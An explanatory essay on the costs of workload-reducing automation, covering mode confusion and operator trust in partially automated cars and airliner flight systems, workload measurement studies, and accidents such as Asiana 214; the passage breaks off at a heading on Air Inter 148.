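# Mode confusion and low trust as costs of automation that reduces workload

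## Why a lighter workload does not settle whether to automate

Automation is any device or system that performs all or part of a function that a person did or could do. People usually justify it by the work it saves, and in aircraft, cars and control rooms much of that work is mental. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task takes up. Steering through heavy traffic, for example, takes up much more than steering along an empty motorway. Even when automation reduces mental workload, the operator may be wrong about what the machine is doing, which researchers call mode confusion, or may not trust the machine enough to use it.

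Two hypothetical drivers own the same model of car. It has lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the middle of the lane, and a cruise control that holds speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. The first driver uses both on her way to work and finds the trip less tiring. One morning she nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole. In this model, that cancels the steering assistance, and a small symbol on the dashboard changes colour. The cruise control keeps running, so the car feels much as it did before, and she does not notice that she has to steer until the road bends. The second driver has never switched lane centring on because he doubts it would handle roadworks, so it saves him no effort.

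Both drivers are invented, but real cars and drivers behave in these ways. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, described how three makers' systems responded when the driver adjusted the steering. Tesla's Autopilot switched lane centring off, Super Cruise suspended it until the driver stopped steering, and ProPILOT Assist left it running. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put sixteen people in a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving and two levels of automation defined by the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, the car steers and holds its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, which a hidden driver in the back seat simulated, the driver may look away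 but must take over on request. Some participants switched Level 2 off without meaning to, and some lost track of which mode the car was in. The study shows that ordinary drivers make these mistakes, but a 45-minute drive with sixteen newcomers cannot show how often owners make them.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covers about two million cars, also lists a driver's failure to notice that the steering feature has cancelled or never engaged among the forms of misuse that may raise the risk of a collision. Tesla issued the recall to resolve an investigation by the American road-safety regulator, but said it did not agree with the regulator's analysis.

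Estimates of how many people resemble the second driver vary widely. In January 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,584 car owners, and 42% said they turned lane-keep assist off at least some of the time. Half of them said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) puts the share at 56% among more than 500 German truck drivers. Yet IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that almost nine in ten American drivers leave their lane departure systems on. Part of the gap probably arises because the British figure includes people who switch the system off only occasionally. The American figure also does not directly measure how many people use lane centring, because lane departure systems step in when a car drifts, whereas lane centring steers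 all the time.

### Types, levels and degree of automation

A machine can take over different kinds of work, and more or less of each. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort the functions that a machine can take over into four types:

- Acquiring information: cameras pick up the lane markings.
- Analysing information: software works out where the car will be in two seconds if nothing changes.
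- Selecting a decision: software picks a steering correction.
- Carrying out an action: a motor turns the wheel.

Lane centring automates all four. A simple lane departure warning automates the first two and leaves the decision and the steering to the driver.

The level of automation is how much of one function the machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions and actions, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-point scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

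| Level | What the machine does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
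| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 4 and 6 in the table differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a navigation system finds a faster route. At level 4, it displays that route, and the car stays on the old one unless the driver makes the change. At level 6, it displays the route with a ten-second countdown and then switches to it unless the driver cancels. A driver who is watching a cyclist for those ten seconds misses only a suggestion at level 4, but at level 6 he ends up on a route he did not choose and may not know about.

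These ten levels are a separate scale from the SAE levels. SAE Level 2 describes a whole car and the driver's duties in it, while level 2 on the ten-point scale describes a machine that lists options.

The degree of automation is a ranking by both type and level, in which later types and higher levels count as more automation. Lane centring therefore ranks above a lane departure warning. Some pairs are harder to rank. For example, one machine might analyse a fault thoroughly but never act, while another analyses it crudely and closes a valve.

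### Modes, and being wrong about them

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) mentions the mild example of text editors, where one key can serve several functions depending on the mode. The Volvo in Gothenburg is a more serious example. A long press on the accelerator made the car go faster in manual driving, but in Level 2 it also switched the automation off. When the car could not detect lane markings, Level 2 stopped steering but kept controlling speed, which is close to the first driver's situation.

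Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what the machine will do in that mode and what will change the mode. A driver using lane centring has it if she knows that the system is on, that it follows the lane markings, and that a tug on the wheel cancels it. Kim and colleagues' definition also includes knowing the driver's own duties. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with the more basic question of whether drivers know which functions their car has.

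Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode is active or how that mode works. The first driver has the wrong mode in mind. Another driver may know that his cruise control is on but expect it to brake for a stop sign, which it cannot detect. Kim and colleagues extend the term to people who understand the mode but do not act accordingly, for example by keeping their hands on the wheel out of habit at Level 3. That behavior is worth studying, but such a driver has no false belief for a clearer display to correct.

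Mode confusion can lead to a mode error, which is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active. It can also lead to an automation surprise, when the machine does something its operator did not expect. The first driver's confusion begins at the pothole, when the assistance cancels and she thinks it is still on. She makes the error at the bend, where she does not steer, and is surprised a second later, as the car drifts towards the line. On a straight road, she might have taken the wheel again for some other reason and never learned that she had been mistaken.

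People who are mistaken about which mode the automation is in do not feel confused, so asking them about it is of limited use. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed drivers of such cars, who gave an average of 4.42 out of 5 to the statement that they always know when the car is in partially automated mode. They may well be right nearly all the time, but a driver who had been wrong without finding out would give the same answer.

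### Trust, and what people do with it

Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is using the automation or acting on its output. A driver may trust lane centring on a motorway but not rely on it because she feels like driving.

In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 American drivers of Level 2 cars about when and why they left the assistance off. Many distrusted it, doubting that it would react to a child running into the road near a school or understand a closed lane. Others enjoyed driving, disliked how sharply the car braked, or worried that its hesitation at a four-way stop would annoy the people behind. More trust would not change the mind of one driver, who accepted that the car could see more than a person can but still preferred to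 take control, "because if something happens, it's still my fault".

Some people do not use a function because they do not know they have it. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars for which a catalogue listed both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping. The figures may be slightly off because they rely on the catalogue rather than an inspection of each car, but so many owners were mistaken that low use cannot be assumed to mean low trust.

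Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. If lane centring works well on marked motorways and badly in roadworks, a driver with well-calibrated trust will trust it on marked motorways but not in roadworks. Poor calibration can lead to misuse, which means relying on automation in situations where one shouldn't, such as leaving the steering to the car on a road without markings. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance and pointed to monitoring failures as one result.

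Disuse is leaving automation unused, or ignoring it, when using it would give a better result. Whether the second driver's choice counts as disuse therefore depends on which result the evaluator cares about. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Cars with ProPILOT Assist appeared to have fewer crashes, but the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where the system offers little, as on fast roads, where drivers are most likely to use it. Other features of the cars or their drivers probably explain the difference. So the second driver may be giving up an easier journey but no safety.

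The two costs also do not divide people into users who are confused and non-users who are wary. In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, Banks and colleagues (2018) filmed drivers of a Tesla Model S on the road and found mode errors together with complacency and too much trust.

### What the 2000 paper claims

Parasuraman and colleagues judge any proposed type and level of automation primarily by its effects on human performance. They discuss four such effects: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next), complacency (the failure to keep checking a machine that usually works), and the loss of skills that the operator no longer practises. They add that automation which creates no trouble in any of these respects may still cause other problems that harm the performance of the whole system, such as mode confusion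 and low operator trust.

Parasuraman and colleagues claim only that mode confusion and low trust can occur. They do not estimate how often either problem occurs or how much harm it does, and they do not analyse these two costs as they analyse the other four effects. Parasuraman's companion article of the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, covers the same four areas, which do not include mode confusion or trust. An evaluator who uses only the parts of the model that were worked out in detail could therefore approve a system without checking for either problem.

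It is hard to dispute that automation can reduce workload and still cause mode confusion or low trust, because the three are different kinds of thing. Workload is an amount of effort. Mode confusion depends on whether a person's belief about the machine's mode is true, which the amount of effort doesn't determine. Trust affects whether a person is willing to rely on the machine, and someone can be unwilling even with correct beliefs about every mode it has.

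A low workload score can even be a symptom of confusion. While the first driver wrongly thinks the car is steering, she spends almost no effort on steering, so a workload questionnaire at that moment would make the automation look excellent. The second driver's case shows that the saving also depends on how much people use the automation. An experimenter who switches lane centring on for every participant measures only the saving while it is on. Suppose it cuts workload by 30% while it is on, and drivers choose to have it on for 40% of their driving. If the rest of their driving is no easier or harder than before, the average saving is 12%.

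None of this makes the three independent in practice. Parasuraman and Riley list workload, along with trust and risk, among the influences on whether people use automation, and they warn that the interactions between such factors, and large differences between individuals, make use difficult to predict. A wary driver who does switch the system on may watch its every move and spend the saved effort on checking. An evaluator thus has to measure each of the three separately, and a sensible order is:

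1. Check that the automation reduces workload in the conditions where people will use it. If it does not, a case that rests on saved effort has already failed.
2. Look for mode confusion, first in the design and then in the behaviour of real operators, and measure how often it occurs.
3. Find out whether operators trust the automation too little or too much for what it can do, and keep that apart from how much they use it.
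4. Change the design to reduce both problems, and measure again, since a change that cures one may worsen the other or use up the workload saving.
5. Weigh the confusion and misplaced trust that remain against the saving that remains, taking into account what a mistake would cost.
6. Choose a level for each type of function, for which Parasuraman and colleagues offer a procedure. The answer may be a high level for gathering information and a low one for acting on it.

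## Checking how much workload the automation removes

Researchers can't observe mental workload directly, so they infer it from what people report, how quickly they react to a signal, and how their bodies respond. Each method misses different aspects of workload, and automation exposes these gaps because it changes the kind of work an operator does as well as the amount.

### Three ways to measure workload

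The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, published in 1988, drew on sixteen experiments to find out what makes people experience a task as hard work. The operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also go through the fifteen possible pairs of these items and pick the one in each pair that matters more to their idea of workload. The number of times they pick an item is its weight *w*. NASA's manual defines the overall score as the weighted average of the six ratings *r*:

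overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the weights and average the ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions, with mixed results on which was more sensitive. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the weighted version because it offers more insight at a reasonable burden on participants.

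Either version of the score can fall even when mental demand stays the same. Suppose lane centring cuts a driver's rating for physical demand from 50 to 10 and leaves her other five ratings unchanged. The plain average falls by almost 7 points. If she picked physical demand in only one of its five pairs, the weighted score falls by less than 3. An evaluator should therefore look at the six ratings separately.

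The ratings are also relative. Hart warns that a person's last task can affect how they rate the next one, and that researchers are far from establishing a general "redline", a score above which workload is too high. But the questionnaire can reveal effort that an onlooker would miss. People sometimes rate an apparently easy monitoring job as very hard work because it is boring.

The detection response task measures workload through reaction time. Every three to five seconds, the driver sees, hears or feels a signal and responds to it. The more of their mental resources driving takes up, the slower they should respond and the more signals they should miss. But drowsiness also slows responses. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Cha (2003) in which 25 people pressed a switch when a red lamp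 lit up. They took 1.06 seconds on average when driving manually and 1.73 seconds when the car drove itself. Many of the drivers complained of drowsiness, so their slower responses with automation don't necessarily mean that it increased their workload.

Physiological measures such as heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and the electrical activity of the brain can track workload throughout a drive without giving the driver an extra task, but they also respond to movement, fatigue and nervousness. Heart rate tends to fall as people get used to an experiment. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), it averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving and 75.6 in highly automated driving. Everyone drove manually first and finished with the automation, so some of that drop may have come from settling in.

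These measures can disagree even when they come from the same drives. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, list a road study of sixteen drivers by Stapel and colleagues (2019). With partial automation on, the drivers reacted more slowly to the signal, which normally indicates more workload. Only the drivers with experience of the system reported less workload, and the drivers' heart rates did not differ. They may have reacted more slowly because supervising the car took effort they did not notice, or because they were under-stimulated, and reaction times alone cannot show which.

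### What partial automation saves in a car

In a meta-analysis, Vasta and Biondi pooled the results of 41 studies that compared manual driving with SAE Level 2 automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving.

The table gives the differences in standardised units, in which 0.2 conventionally counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A positive number means that the automation reduced workload compared with manual driving.

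| Type of measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All measures together | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Self-report | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Physiological | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Behavioural, mostly detection response | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |

A non-significant difference means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. The same data might be just as unsurprising if there were a useful one, so the result does not prove that two things are equal. To argue for equality, an evaluator should decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 0.2 either way, the interval for all measures together passes. The interval for self-report fails because it runs from a trivial increase in workload to a saving of almost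 half a standard unit.

The overall figure is therefore fairly good evidence against a large average reduction in workload, but it averages measures that point in opposite directions. Self-reports lean towards a reduction and reaction times towards an increase. Vasta and Biondi caution that slow reactions can be a sign of too little workload. If that happened here, the reaction times also point to a reduction, and the average has cancelled out two results that point the same way.

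Vasta and Biondi conclude that a real difference is unlikely, partly because they found signs of publication bias. Studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, and including them would probably move the average closer to zero. This makes a large undetected reduction in workload even less plausible, but it does not help interpret the reaction times.

The self-reports also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and side tasks may be one reason. In five studies, drivers had the same side task in both modes, and they reported clearly more workload in manual driving (a difference of 0.578, interval 0.308 to 0.847). In the twelve studies without a side task, the difference was 0.059 (interval −0.262 to 0.381). Perhaps drivers notice the capacity that automation frees only when they have another task to use it for. But the two groups of studies may differ in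 other ways, and the first group is small.

### The earlier picture

A decade earlier, the reduction in workload looked much larger. De Winter and colleagues pooled questionnaire scores from 32 studies on a scale from 0 to 100%. Average workload was 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in what they called highly automated driving, where the car also steers. Highly automated driving had the lower score in all fifteen studies that compared it with manual driving.

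Twelve pooled studies counted how many small tasks drivers completed on a display in the car. Drivers completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 261% as many in highly automated driving. Some of that increase probably reflects freedom to look away from the road more than spare mental capacity. The few studies that used tasks requiring no looking, such as mental arithmetic or a guessing game, found no significant differences.

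The two reviews might differ for several reasons. De Winter and colleagues' workload averages use only self-reports, and Vasta and Biondi's self-report results also lean towards lower workload with automation. Many of the older studies simulated cars that the driver did not have to watch all the time, whereas a Level 2 driver must supervise throughout. Six of the fifteen comparisons come from two papers by Young and Stanton, whose participants all had a figure-comparison side task. Their workload ratings fell from 54–66% in manual driving to 11–24% with automation, which fits the pattern Vasta and Biondi found for side tasks.

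Almost all the older experiments used simulators, but this is a weaker explanation because Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload results between simulators and real roads.

The older review is thus a poor guide to how much a Level 2 car reduces its driver's workload. It remains relevant to systems that let the driver stop watching. Level 2 drivers must keep watching, so Vasta and Biondi's result does not show that higher degrees of automation fail to reduce workload.

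### Where the spare attention goes

In Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, drivers using partial automation looked less at the road and more at other things, a medium-sized difference of 0.513 (interval 0.294 to 0.733). They also did more side tasks, such as texting or using the radio, but the evidence for this is weaker. The overall difference was 0.281 (interval 0.050 to 0.513) and came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads it was 0.109 and not significant. Drivers may have been more careful on real roads, but in some of those studies a researcher was watching or the rules restricted phone use, so the real-road figure may understate what people do alone.

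Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload. When driving becomes too easy, they get bored and look for something else to do, and their total workload returns to roughly where it was. If this is right, a questionnaire can show no drop in workload even though the automation has taken over much of the work. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation, but the explanation fits both the unchanged workload and the drivers' tendency to look away from the road.

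Drivers may look away from the road to supervise the automation. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them no side task. While the car drove, participants looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and whether automated driving was available. Some of this was presumably supervision. In Vasta and Biondi's results, glances at the instrument panel also increased more (0.655) than other glances off the road (0.395). A driver looking at the dashboard may be checking which mode the car is in, which is part of supervising it, or just changing the music.

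### Clumsy automation

Average workload over a whole drive or flight can also hide when the work occurs. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work in quiet phases and adds work in busy ones. The added work often comes from setting up the machine and entering data.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines for three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed views on how automation affected their workload. They based these opinions on comparisons with older aircraft they had flown, so the opinions don't measure the size of the effect. *Human factors of the high technology cockpit* describes a similar trade, with less visible physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives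 and monitoring.

Besides aircraft, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* names nuclear plants, air traffic control and operating theatres as places where automation could raise peak workload or change how people cope with it. For example, an anaesthetist who normally puts off minor jobs during a crisis may be unable to put off setting up a monitor.

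In an invented example, pilots rate their workload from 0 to 100 during the departure, cruise and arrival of a two-hour flight. Ten minutes before landing, a controller assigns a different runway. Pilots flying by hand turn towards it, while pilots using the automation have to type the new approach into the flight computer and check that the aircraft is following it, with little time to correct a mistake.

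| Phase | Length | Rating by hand | Rating with automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departure | 20 minutes | 50 | 45 |
| Cruise | 80 minutes | 40 | 15 |
| Arrival | 20 minutes | 60 | 75 |
| Average over the flight | 120 minutes | 45 | 30 |

The average weights each rating by the length of its phase. With automation, it is (20 × 45 + 80 × 15 + 20 × 75) / 120 = 30. The average has fallen by a third, so an evaluator who saw only that figure would approve the system. But the peak has risen from 60 to 75, in the phase where the pilots have the least time to recover from a mistake.

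If the pilots fly the arrival by hand, and switching the automation off takes no effort, their rating for that phase returns to 60. The average falls further, to 27.5, and the peak is no higher than it was without automation. Leaving automation off in a busy phase can therefore be good judgement rather than disuse.

Drivers seem to make similar choices. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked in a simulator. People used it for less of the time in more complex driving environments, and doing mental arithmetic had no significant effect on their use. However, the brake pedal did nothing while the cruise control was on, which may have put people off using it in heavy traffic. The study did not measure whether they were right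 to switch it off, but it suggests that a reduction in workload measured on an open road may not be available where drivers need it most.

### What an evaluator should record

The basic record is the operator's workload in each phase of the task, with and without the automation, along with how long the phase lasted and how much of that time the automation was on. The phases should include whatever makes the real job busy, such as a late change of plan or a handover. Set-up, data entry, checking and taking back control all count toward the total workload, even when they happen before the automation starts or after it stops.

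Evaluators should pair self-reported workload with at least one other kind of measure, and have half the participants start with the automation and half without. Participants should have time to learn the system, and sessions should be long enough for boredom to set in. In a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues (2013), drivers gave manual and automated driving similar workload ratings after 10 and 30 minutes, and manual driving became more demanding only in the 50-minute drive. Because there is no agreed redline for peak workload, evaluators also need to record performance at the peak, including problems such as missed radio calls or late corrections.

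Finally, the evaluator should record whether the operator's freed attention goes to the road or process, to the automation's own displays, or to something unrelated. The evaluator should also look more closely at any very low workload rating from a phase where the operator still has duties, since it may be a sign of mode confusion.

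## How operators lose track of what mode the automation is in

The simplest mode error occurs when a person forgets which of a device's two modes is active. For example, an oven might have one dial that sets the temperature in one mode and the timer in the other. A cook who wants 45 more minutes turns the dial to 45 while the oven is in temperature mode, and the oven starts to cool. The oven changes mode only when she presses a button, so she could have kept track by remembering what she had pressed. Her false belief did no harm until she acted on it, and she can see the mistake on the display immediately.

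Early research on mode errors mostly studied simple devices of this kind, such as word processors. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that more capable and more autonomous systems have created new kinds of mode problem. Suppose the oven also drops to a "keep warm" setting when the timer runs out. The cook puts in a second tray, thinking the oven is still at baking heat, and walks away. This time her error is failing to turn the heat back up, rather than pressing something wrong. Remembering her own actions would not have helped, because the oven changed mode on its own.

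### Mode changes that nobody commands

Airline pilots program a route into the flight management system, a set of computers that can steer the aircraft and control its height and speed. The system can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a safety limit, or as a side effect of something the pilots do.

In almost every climb, shortly before the aircraft reaches the altitude the pilot has set, the autopilot switches to a mode called altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, describes what can happen when an air traffic controller assigns a new altitude, below the aircraft's present height, just after capture has begun. The pilot dials it in, but the autopilot is no longer responding to new altitudes, so the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off. The height at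 which capture starts also varies from flight to flight, so pilots cannot memorise it.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a safety limit on the Boeing 737-300. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen. If that rate is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to level change mode to bring the speed back. The rate of climb or descent may then change sharply even though the pilots have touched nothing.

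A mode change is harder to foresee when it is a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Its "open descent" mode put the engines at idle and ignored any altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot did this without realising that he was within 200 feet of the earlier target. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

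These cases follow roughly the same sequence:

1. The pilot selects a mode and a target, and knows what both of them are.
2. A condition that the pilot is not watching comes true, and the automation changes mode.
3. A short label changes on a display, while the aircraft may fly much as before.
4. The pilot still believes that the old mode is active and sees no reason to intervene.
5. The aircraft does something that the pilot did not expect.

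Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally discover their mistake only when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through its target altitude, rather than when the mode label changes. The time they have left to recover depends on how close they are to the ground or to other aircraft.

Pilots can also lose track of the mode when a change they expect does not happen. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, cites Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 shot down in 1983. The crew probably did not realise that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode, and Barshi considers this part of the likely explanation for the loss of the aircraft.

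### Why operators miss the change

Even when their workload is low, an operator may fail to notice a mode change because they misunderstand how the automation works, because the machine gives little sign of the change, or because they are focused on something else.

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a machine works, and holding a wrong one takes no effort. One crew in Sarter and Woods's research had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer, and the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have begun its descent. By the time they worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots, and the computer then had the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path. The crew had created the problem during the climb or cruise, but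 they believed the computer was ready to start the descent, and nothing in level flight showed them otherwise.

Pilots can miss weak feedback even when they are looking in the right place. In a simulator, Sarter and Woods cut off the glide slope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The corresponding symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at directly, yet some took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but the observation suggests that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault. Pilots can also miss symbols that are added. Boeing researchers quoted in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008) found that 30–40% of mode changes went undetected, although a green box briefly appeared around each new label.

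Pilots can lose track of the mode because a quiet flight lets their attention drift. Rosenkrans recounts an incident in which a DC-9 had levelled off at 34,000 feet and its first officer, while cleaning the controls with a wet wipe, knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. The captain later reported that light turbulence had kept them from noticing the slow climb at once, and an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilots presumably knew the difference between holding an altitude and climbing, and the flying demanded little of them, but they had no reason to check a mode they had not meant to change.

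These causes also reinforce one another. Sarter and Woods point out that a pilot in steady flight does not need to watch the mode labels continuously, but does need to know when a change is coming so that he can look at the right label at the right time. A pilot with a wrong mental model will therefore look at the wrong time. If the display also gives little sign of the change, he will miss the evidence that could have corrected his model. An evaluator should still try to tell the causes apart, since explaining a mode more thoroughly will not help pilots who already understand it but cannot see when it starts.

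Most of the automation surprises that pilots report happen during arrival and approach, when crews are preparing to land and controllers often change their instructions. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 surprises that American airline crews had reported to a confidential safety database in 2012. Of these, 55% occurred during arrival and approach and only 13% in the cruise. Trippe and Mauro suggest that some of the problems had lain dormant earlier in the flight, which would fit the crew who left the wrong cruise altitude in the computer. A low workload measured in the cruise is therefore not evidence that the crew understand what the aircraft will do during the descent.

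### What Sarter and Woods found

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system. These percentages are a weak guide to pilots in general, because only 15% replied and those who had experienced problems may have been more willing to answer.

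The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. They included 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did. A further 54 reports concerned data that the computer rejected because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. This problem can distract a crew at a bad moment, but it is not mode confusion.

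Sarter and Woods used these incidents to design an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as the air traffic controller. The experimenters staged some events in the simulator, such as the loss of the glide slope, and asked the pilots how they would handle others.

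The pilots coped well with routine work. Fewer than six of the twenty had any difficulty changing a route, setting up an approach or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about what the automation would do next.

One question was about the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically. During take-off, it moves the throttles forward to take-off power, and the pilot cannot override it by hand below 64 knots. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect it, or the throttles will move forward again after he pulls them back. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left this step out when they described how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three realised they had missed it, and two suggested holding the throttles back by hand. One of the four who included the step thought it was just standard procedure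 and did not know what it was for.

| What the pilots needed to know | Pilots who fully knew it, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| To disconnect the autothrottle when stopping at 40 knots | 4, including one who did not know why |
| Which two autothrottle mode labels to expect during the take-off run | 5 |
| The height at which the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the radio signals to the runway | 3 |

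Pilots need to know how to leave the approach mode because a controller may tell them to turn away at once to avoid another aircraft. When asked how to leave it, seven pilots knew no way, and six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

Experience helped with some problems. All six trainees failed to say what would happen if they climbed too steeply in vertical speed mode, compared with five of the fourteen experienced pilots. Five trainees, but only two experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once and then forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it. But five experienced pilots and three trainees switched on the approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

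The experiment shows that pilots who could operate the system in ordinary flight had large gaps in their understanding of it. It cannot show how often such gaps cause trouble in service, because Sarter and Woods chose the events to expose weaknesses they already suspected. Some results also rest on what pilots said rather than what they did. A pilot who forgot about the autothrottle in conversation might notice it in a real take-off when the levers moved under his hand. But pilots may also do worse under real pressure than in a calm cockpit before departure.

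The pilots did not always know about the gaps in their understanding of the automation. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots avoid trouble by sticking to a few familiar methods, and so don't find out what they have misunderstood. If so, surveys that ask pilots how well they understand the automation will underestimate these gaps.

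### Asiana 214: speed control that was no longer active

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the final approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude he had set was above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this switched the autothrottle to "hold", in which it stays on but does not control speed, and the pilots did not notice the change.

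The aircraft then slowed down and sank below the correct path, with its engines still at idle. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it could no longer climb away by the time the crew tried to abandon the landing. The autothrottle had stopped controlling speed because of an action the pilot took for another purpose, not because it had failed. The pilot at Bangalore had similarly changed mode by choosing a lower altitude.

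The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, along with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB also cited, as a contributing factor, the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described adequately. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014), the agency's acting chairman said that the crew had relied too much on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted.

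Mode confusion was an established part of this accident but does not fully explain it. The crew could have read their speed from the airspeed indicator whatever they believed about the autothrottle. Their false belief may help explain why they did not, since people have less reason to check a quantity they think a machine is controlling. The confusion occurred while the crew were busy correcting an approach that had gone wrong.

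### Air Inter 148: two descent modes and one selector

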